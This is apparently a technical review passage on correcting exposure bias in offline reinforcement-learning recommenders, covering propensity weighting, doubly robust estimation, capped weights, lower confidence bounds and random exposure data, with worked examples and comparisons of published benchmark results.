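The result on Yahoo!R3 also gives a reason to suspect wrong propensities. SOFA's weights, which depend on the rating, led to a better policy on the same data when the test used a completed table. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that weights based on the rating nearly halved the error of matrix factorisation on random songs, while weights based on the song raised it slightly. So a useful correction is possible with this log, at least with a simpler user model. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the weighted policy lost most of the plain policy's advantage over chance. It picked songs worth 1.93 stars on average, compared with 2.15 for the plain policy and about 1.8 for songs drawn at random.

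Neither paper explains how the propensities were calculated. Gao and colleagues write that IPS reweights "all items", which suggests one weight per item based on its popularity. *Unbiased Implicit Recommendation and Propensity Estimation* criticises earlier IPS methods for this shortcut, because setting an item's exposure probability to a power of its popularity doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the true propensity.

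Estimating a clip's exposure from its popularity can erase real differences in appeal. Suppose a service shows two clips to 1,000 users each, and one gets 400 clicks and the other 100. If developers measure popularity by clicks, they will estimate that the first clip had four times the exposure and give each of its clicks a quarter of the weight. The two clips then end up with the same weighted total. Counting showings instead of clicks avoids this mistake, but one number per clip still can't reflect that a recommender shows cooking clips mainly to people who like cooking.

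Developers could distinguish between the two explanations by fitting the weighted user model to several random halves of the log and training a policy on each fitted model. If variance is the cause, the policies should favour different bad videos, since each half contains different lucky responses. If the propensities are wrong, the policies would favour the same bad videos each time, and more data wouldn't help.

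Poor tuning, such as a badly chosen limit on the weights or no limit at all, could also have caused much of the drop. Gao and colleagues searched for good settings for every method, but they list the values they tried only for their own method.

### Where the weights entered

The weighted policy may not have been trained on a corrected user model. Gao and colleagues write in their methods description that they implemented IPS in a user model based on DeepFM and then trained the policy, and their discussion of the results agrees. But between those two passages, they write that the plain version, IPS and two other methods all use the same DeepFM model with fixed parameters, so that any difference comes only from the policies.

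These statements conflict if taken literally, because fitting a model with weights changes its parameters. "The same model" may mean the same type of network, or the user model may have been fitted without weights, with the weights applied while the policy learned. Zhang and colleagues' description is closer to the second reading, because they say that the policy learns from a reweighted dataset and that all the model-based methods share one user model for each dataset.

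If the weights were applied only during policy training, the drop on KuaiRand would be almost no evidence about the effect of correcting a user model. It would resemble the earlier IRecGAN result, in which importance ratios made a policy trained directly on the log worse. Two of the three passages in the 2023 paper suggest that the user model itself was corrected, so that reading is still more likely. The published code should show which reading is right.

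### One set of results in several papers

The same figures appear in several papers, which makes the comparison look better supported than it is. For KuaiRec and KuaiRand, the 2025 results of Zhang and colleagues match the 2023 results in both the averages and the reported variation. Reinforcement learning starts from random parameters and samples random sessions, so independent runs would not match this closely.

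Zhang and colleagues report their results to four decimal places, but the 2023 paper gives only three. They must have either had more than the published table, perhaps the original result files, or rerun the code with the same random seeds. In either case, their results would not be an independent test.

Shu, Sha and colleagues (2025) repeat the same figures for Coat, Yahoo!R3 and KuaiRand in *Reward Balancing Revisited*. They leave out KuaiRec, so in their table weighting beats the plain version on one dataset out of three instead of two out of four. IPS appears to have failed on KuaiRand in only one experiment, although counting these papers as separate experiments would give three failures.

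Some newer comparisons omit the IPS baseline. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, for example, tests nine methods on KuaiRec and KuaiRand, and none of the methods uses IPS.

A proper repetition would need only modest resources. *EasyRL4Rec* (2024) provides a code library with ready-made test environments based on five public datasets. Zhang and colleagues completed each of their trials within ten hours on a single graphics card. At that rate, training both versions with five random seeds on all four datasets would take 40 trials and at most 400 hours on one card.

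A live test would be more convincing. The live tests of GALILEO and DEMER involved couriers and drivers, and neither included a policy trained on an uncorrected user model. To measure the effect of a correction, a service would have to randomly assign users to two policies that differ only in the weights used to fit their user models.

### What the test environments can detect

Most of KuaiRand's "true" rewards are predictions. Kuaishou inserted 1,186,059 randomly chosen videos into the feeds of 27,285 users, or about 43 per user. These cover 0.57 per cent of the user-video pairs in the test, and a model predicts the rewards for the rest. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* uses a version in which that model is matrix factorisation.

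This makes every score on KuaiRand less reliable, but it probably doesn't explain why the weighted policy did so badly. Each video received about 156 random showings on average, whether or not the old recommender had favoured it. Errors in the completed table could halve the weighted policy's score only if the table's values were too low for the particular videos that this policy picked.

Smaller differences are harder to trust because, with 43 responses per user, matrix factorisation can capture broad tastes but will miss many unusual ones. Suppose a corrected user model rightly predicts that a few people love an obscure opera video that most people dislike. The completed table may wrongly show that those few dislike it too, and a policy that acts on the correct prediction will then score lower.

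KuaiRec has real responses to nearly every user-video pair in its test table, but few of its videos are rarely exposed. The other dataset has more rarely exposed items but few real responses to check predictions against, so neither is well suited to testing whether correction moves errors to those items.

Another problem is that the quitting rule rewards variety whatever its cause. Suppose each video has one category, and a policy picks at random from ten equally likely categories. If users quit when a category repeats within the last four videos, sessions last 4.9 videos on average. If noise in the user model spreads the picks over 20 categories, sessions last 7.4 videos. Even if users then watch only 0.6 of each video instead of 0.8, the total reward rises from 3.9 to 4.5, so the noisier user model raises the score although the recommendations are worse.

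The weighted policy's small gain on KuaiRec could have come about in this way, since its sessions got longer and its videos no better.

The strictness of the rule also varies between papers. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* checks for repeated tags over a window of ten videos, while the 2023 comparison uses a window of four. Total rewards from two papers may therefore differ even if the policies are equally good.

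### Measuring the error directly

None of the studies described so far reports predicted minus true reward for the items a policy chose, grouped by how often those items had been shown to users. This measurement would directly show whether correction removes exploitable error or moves it elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues plot the difference between true and estimated rewards during training for their own method and two others, on KuaiRec and Coat. Their method had the smallest differences throughout and collected the most reward of the three. But the plot doesn't include the plain or IPS versions, and it doesn't separate common items from rare ones.

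KuaiRec is a good place to start because nearly every true response is known. For each video a policy picks, researchers would record the predicted reward, the true reward, and the number of responses to that video in the training log. They would then sort the picks into groups by that number. The exploitable error is the sum, over all groups, of

share of picks in the group × average overrating in the group

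Reporting both parts is essential, as these invented figures show:

| User model | Share of picks that are rare videos | Overrating of common videos | Overrating of rare videos | Exploitable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Weighted, if error is removed | 10% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Weighted, if error is moved | 50% | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the user model overrates both kinds of video less than the plain model does, but the exploitable error is higher because the policy picks five times as many rare videos. An accuracy test would show an improvement, even if it reported rare videos separately.

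The measure of overrating should be signed, because squared or absolute errors would mix overestimates with underestimates. It would also help to measure overrating for videos drawn at random from each group. If the model overrates random rare videos by 0.02 and the policy's rare picks by 0.25, most of the error comes from the policy selecting videos the model happens to overrate. If both figures are 0.25, the model overrates rare videos in general.

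Researchers would have to create the rarely exposed videos themselves, for example by taking 1,000 of the 3,327 test videos and deleting all but about 20 of each one's responses from the training log. They could make two versions of the log. In the first, they would delete responses at random, which would add noise without adding selection. In the second, they would delete mostly low responses, which would also add selection, with probabilities they know because they chose them. If weighting raised the exploitable error in the first log, noise would be the likely reason. Researchers could use the second log to measure how much a correction helps when its propensities for the deleted responses are right.

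The 2023 comparison ran 100 test sessions per epoch, which gave about 1,600 picks on KuaiRec. A group that made up 2 per cent of those picks would contain only about 32. Running one 15-video session for each of the 1,411 users in the table, without the quitting rule, would give about 21,000 picks. Fixing the session length would also stop the variety of a policy's picks from affecting how many it contributes.

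KuaiRand could provide a check based on real clicks. Because Kuaishou chose its inserted videos at random, about 0.57 per cent of any policy's picks will be videos that the same user saw in the random sample. If the policy picked 20 videos for each of the 27,285 users, about 3,100 picks would have a real response, without anyone having to complete the table. The match isn't perfect, because the users gave those responses at a different point in their viewing history. But 3,100 responses are enough to distinguish a click rate of 0.43 from one of 0.22, and splitting them into five equal exposure groups would still leave about 600 in each.

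## Ways to limit the noise that correction leaves

If a few heavily weighted responses caused the weighted policy's failure on KuaiRand, reducing their influence should help. Developers can limit the weights, change the loss that uses them, or lower the predictions that rest on little data. They can also show rare items to more people, the only one of these remedies that adds information. The imaginary catalogue of 100 common and 900 rare items can be used to compare them.

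### Capping the weights

The simplest remedy replaces the weight 1/p with

min(1/p, M)

where M is the cap. A response with a propensity of 0.005 normally has a weight of 200. A cap of 20 cuts the variance it adds to the loss to a hundredth, but also cuts its influence to a tenth of what an unbiased estimate needs. A lower cap therefore means less noise and more of the original exposure bias.

In the catalogue, each response to a rare item had a weight of 50.9, which raised the prediction for the luckiest poor item to 0.176. Capping the weights at 5 lowers that prediction to 0.114, still above the best common item's 0.104. The common item ranks higher only if the cap is below about 1.3, and a response to a rare item then counts for little more than it would without weighting.

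Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, tried caps from 1 to infinity on search logs from Yandex. They scored each list of results by its clicks multiplied by the capped weight, using the list's share of the log as its propensity. Without a cap, this score ranks lists by their average clicks, so a list shown only once can rank first by chance. With a cap of 1, it ranks them by total clicks, which favours the lists the old system showed most. Capped weights did about as well as the lower confidence bounds described below when the value of a list was the sum of its items' values, and worse when it was not.

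### Self-normalised weights and propensity overfitting

Weights can also distort the estimated reward of a whole policy. Suppose a log contains 100 users, each of whom saw one of 100 items chosen at random. A user's favourite item earns a reward of 2 and every other item earns 1. A policy that repeats each logged choice has a ratio ω of 1 / 0.01, or 100, on every row. Its weighted average reward is therefore at least 100, but its true average is about 1.01, and no policy can average more than 2.

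Subtracting 2 from every reward shouldn't change which policy is best. But a policy that avoids every logged choice then has an estimated reward of 0, the same as a perfect policy, because all its weights are zero. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call this failure *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. Training raises the estimated reward by changing the sum of the weights, without finding better recommendations.

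Their remedy divides by that sum:

estimated reward = Σ ωy / Σ ω

The policy that copies the log now scores about 1.01, because the factor of 100 cancels. The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest logged rewards, but it has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. In tests on classification tasks, the new estimator consistently outperformed the ordinary weighted one.

An earlier method subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the policy's score, to discourage policies that depend on a few large weights. Swaminathan and Joachims warn that propensity overfitting can also affect this error estimate. For example, if a policy avoids every logged choice, all its weighted rewards are zero, so their estimated variance is zero too.

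Dividing by the weights creates a different problem when the new policy can choose items that the old one never showed. Suppose one in ten of the new policy's picks appears in the log, with an average reward of 0.6, and the log has no data on the rest. The ordinary estimate is 0.06, which gives the unknown items a reward of zero. The self-normalised estimate is 0.06 / 0.1, or 0.6, which gives them the same average reward as the known ones. Jeunen and colleagues point out that training can then raise the estimate by moving the policy away from the logged data.

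Self-normalisation does little to reduce noise in a user model trained with fixed propensities. The weights then sum to a constant, so dividing the loss by that sum only changes the relative strength of the penalty. The weights in the catalogue already averaged 1, and the lucky item still ranked first.

### Doubly robust estimation

IPS uses only logged pairs, so the loss changes with which pairs happen to enter the log. *Doubly robust estimation* adds a second model, the *imputation model*, which predicts the user model's error on every pair. If d̂ is that predicted error, the loss is

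L_DR = (1/N) Σ [d̂ + o × (d − d̂) / p̂]

The first term fills in the whole table, and the second uses the logged responses to correct the imputation model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to recommendation in *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019). *Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* (2022) cites that paper and several later variants of the method.

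The expected loss falls short of the true one by

(1/N) Σ (d − d̂) × (1 − p/p̂)

Each term multiplies the imputation model's mistake by the propensity's mistake. If either is zero for every pair, so is the total. For a pair with a true error of 1 and a true propensity of 0.1, the average contributions to the loss are as follows:

| Predicted error | Estimated propensity | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
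| 1 (right) | 0.02 (wrong) | 5 | 1 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.1 (right) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 (slightly wrong) | 0.02 (wrong) | 5 | 1.8 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.02 (wrong) | 5 | −7 |

In the last row, the propensity is five times too small, so the method subtracts the imputation model's mistake five times instead of once. The result is further from the truth than the IPS estimate, and it is negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

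The propensity and imputation models are likely to fail together, because developers usually fit both to the same log. With the chess video, the propensity model doesn't account for the unrecorded searches, and an imputation model trained on the 13 viewers reproduces their high average. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (Kweon, 2024) analyses how miscalibration in the two models limits doubly robust methods. A model is miscalibrated if, for instance, events it gives a 10% probability happen 20% of the time. Kweon's method recalibrates both models, allowing for differences between users, and improved results on real datasets.

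A good imputation model also reduces noise. With correct propensities, the variance depends on (d − d̂)² instead of d², so predicting every error to within 20 per cent cuts the variance to at most a twenty-fifth. But this only reduces noise that comes from which pairs happen to be logged, and the lucky item's estimate is too high because of how its 20 viewers happened to respond. Even if the imputation model correctly assumes a click rate of 0.05 for that item, the correction adds the 0.20 difference between that and the logged rate, which returns the estimate to 0.25.

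### Penalising large weights

Raja and Vats use a *propensity regulariser*, which penalises large weights during training. They add it to a ranking loss that teaches the model to score an item the user clicked above another item:

−Σ (π / π_b) × log σ(score of clicked item − score of other item)

The paper sets the strength of the regulariser to 0.1 but doesn't give its formula, which makes the method hard to assess. If the weights are fixed before training, a penalty that depends only on them is a constant and doesn't affect training. To have an effect, the term would have to shrink the weights themselves, much like a cap, or constrain the model's scores for heavily weighted pairs.

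The regulariser made early training steadier on film ratings with simulated exposure, and Raja and Vats call its final score competitive, so its main benefit seems to be stability. They plot these results but give no table of scores, and they don't report whether the top-ranked items were overrated.

### Lower confidence bounds

Another approach leaves the weights alone and lowers uncertain predictions before the policy uses them. A *lower confidence bound* is a value that the true reward probably exceeds. A simple version is

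estimated reward − 2 × standard error

Applied to the raw click rates in the catalogue, it gives:

| Item | Clicks / exposures | Logged rate | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiest poor rare item | 5 / 20 | 0.25 | 0.097 | 0.056 |
| Best common item | 1,075 / 10,000 | 0.108 | 0.003 | 0.101 |
| Good rare item | 6 / 20 | 0.30 | 0.102 | 0.095 |

The policy now chooses the common item. The bound keeps it from choosing the false winner, but also keeps it from choosing the good item, whose true rate is three times that of any common one. Lower bounds can therefore concentrate recommendations on items that are already popular.

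The policy still recommends the good item in about 39 per cent of logs, where it gets the seven clicks needed to lift its bound above the common item's. Averaged over all logs, the policy gets a true click rate of about 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the weighted model and 0.12 for the unweighted one. If the good item doesn't exist, the policy gets about 0.10 and the weighted model only 0.05. In this catalogue, then, using the bound keeps most of the benefit of weighting and avoids nearly all of the harm, without needing any propensities.

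The simple formula breaks down when data are very sparse. An item with one exposure and one click has a logged rate of 1 and an estimated standard error of 0, so its bound is also 1. Cief and colleagues use a safer formula:

logged rate − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of exposures and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate lies below the bound. With δ at 0.05, the formula subtracts 1.22 after one exposure and 0.27 after 20. The good rare item then drops to 0.03, so guarding against lucky items this way loses even more good ones. A Bayesian version, with a prior distribution over click rates, did better in most of their experiments.

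They also prove a limit on how much a policy can lose by choosing the item with the highest bound. Suppose each item's estimate is within c of its true value, where c is the amount subtracted to get the bound and varies by item. The best item's bound is then at most 2c below its true value. The chosen item's bound is at least as high, and its true value is no lower than its bound, so the loss is at most twice the best item's c, however uncertain the other items are.

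That guarantee is useful only if the log has plenty of data on the best item. For the guarantee to hold with 95 per cent probability across the whole catalogue, the maximum loss is about 0.04 if the best item has 10,000 exposures. If the best item has only 20, the maximum loss is about 1.0, which guarantees nothing because click rates can't differ by more than 1.

Buckman and colleagues describe the same trade-off for reinforcement learning. As the strength of pessimism rises from 0 to 1, the term for the largest possible overestimate shrinks to zero, but uncertainty about a good policy counts up to twice as much. They conclude that the best strength is generally somewhere in between. They compare this approach with penalising policies for departing from the log, as IRecGAN does in a different form. Such a penalty may never lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data.

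To test their bounds, Cief and colleagues took the ten most frequent queries in the Yandex log and fitted a click model to serve as the ground truth. In each of 500 runs, they drew a sample of 1,000 searches and generated new clicks from the model. At almost every setting of δ, lists chosen by lower bounds came closer to the best possible value than lists chosen by plain estimates. When they varied the sample size from 50 to 500,000 searches, the gain was largest at 50,000. With very little data, even the good lists were too uncertain for the bounds to help much.

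When the bounds relied on the wrong model of how people click, weighting did better in one test, but the bounds did better when the assumed and true models were swapped. The bounds tested were narrower than the theory recommends, because the recommended ones were too conservative. The experiments involved search results, without a policy planning over a session, so they support the principle more than any particular setting for recommenders.

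When the user model is a neural network, it doesn't provide an exposure count for each prediction, so developers have to estimate its uncertainty. They can do this, for example, by switching off random units and measuring how much repeated predictions vary. If a prediction about an unfamiliar item is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, the penalty for uncertainty will be too small.

Bounds also don't correct selection bias. The divisive song has 456 logged ratings that average 4.16 stars, with a standard error of about 0.08, so its lower bound is 4.0, although its true average is 1.8. More listeners would move the bound closer to 4.16. A bound alone would leave nearly all of the exploitable error in place. Rating-based weights can remove the selection error, and a bound can then limit the noise that remains.

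### Collecting random exposures

More data can separate the good item from the lucky one. Suppose the service shows each of the 900 rare items to 200 more users chosen at random, which takes 180,000 exposures. Each item then has 220 exposures. The luckiest poor item has about 22 clicks, a logged rate of 0.10, while the good item has about 66, a rate of 0.30. With this much data, a poor item will almost never match the good one by chance.

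Lower bounds are still useful after this. If the catalogue contains no good rare item, a poor one will outscore the best common item on raw click rates in about a quarter of logs. Subtracting two standard errors lowers the luckiest poor item to about 0.06, well below the common item's 0.10. If there is a good rare item, the same subtraction leaves it at 0.24, so it no longer ranks below the common item.

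Showing a poor item instead of a common one loses 0.05 clicks on average, so collecting the data loses about 9,000 clicks in total. If the good item exists, each later recommendation of it gains 0.20 clicks over a common item, and 45,000 recommendations make up the loss. If it doesn't exist, the service has given up most of those clicks to learn that its rare items are poor.

Most of the 180,000 exposures go to items that already look bad. The service could instead retest only items with at least three clicks in their first 20 exposures. That would include about 68 poor items and miss the good one in only about 4 per cent of logs. The retest needs about 14,000 exposures and loses roughly 700 clicks. Developers should judge these items by the new responses alone, because the items were selected partly for their luck in the old responses. But the new data don't represent the whole catalogue,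 so developers can't use them as they stand to estimate propensities or to test a user model on typical items.

Sani and colleagues studied how to combine a small random sample with a large ordinary log. They first train a small network, the teacher, on random responses only. A larger network, the student, then learns from all the responses while staying close to the teacher on pairs that have no response:

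average error on all responses + γ × average gap between student and teacher on unlogged pairs

The number γ sets how closely the student follows the teacher. They trained on a fifth of the random ratings, about 10,800 on Yahoo!R3 and 930 on Coat, and counted only a rating of 5 as a like. The table gives the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen other one, a measure called AUC:

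| Training data | Yahoo!R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings only | 0.614 | 0.676 |
| Both kinds, simply pooled | 0.631 | 0.749 |
| Teacher and student | 0.787 | 0.837 |

Pooling the random ratings with the self-chosen ones adds little on Yahoo!R3, where the self-chosen ratings include many 5s and greatly outnumber the random ones. Using the random sample to guide the predictions for unlogged pairs works much better.

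But a model can rank items well and still predict their rewards poorly. On Yahoo!R3, the student with the best AUC had a cross-entropy (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) of 0.209, compared with 0.112 for the model trained only on random ratings. Predicting a 3 per cent chance of a like for every song would give about 0.13. The student's ranking could still help a policy that picks the top song, but its probabilities could badly mislead a policy that adds up predicted rewards over a session. The experiments didn't train a policy of this second kind.

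Sani and colleagues also tested a setting closer to a live service, in which each model's own scores decided which logged responses it learned from next. Over 20 rounds, with random ratings making up about 5 per cent of the data, the best AUC on Yahoo!R3 fell only to 0.769. They then made the selection less greedy with *Thompson sampling*, which draws one plausible version of the model at random and picks the items that this version scores highest. Uncertain items are then sometimes picked, but the service doesn't have to show every item equally often. Thompson sampling raised the AUC in all eight comparisons, by between 0.005 and 0.101.

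They say that services collect little random data because collecting it harms user satisfaction and revenue, but they don't measure the harm. Lost clicks are only part of the harm, since a few poor recommendations in a row might make someone close the app. A service could estimate the full harm by inserting random items for some users and not others, then comparing how long the two groups stay and how often they return.
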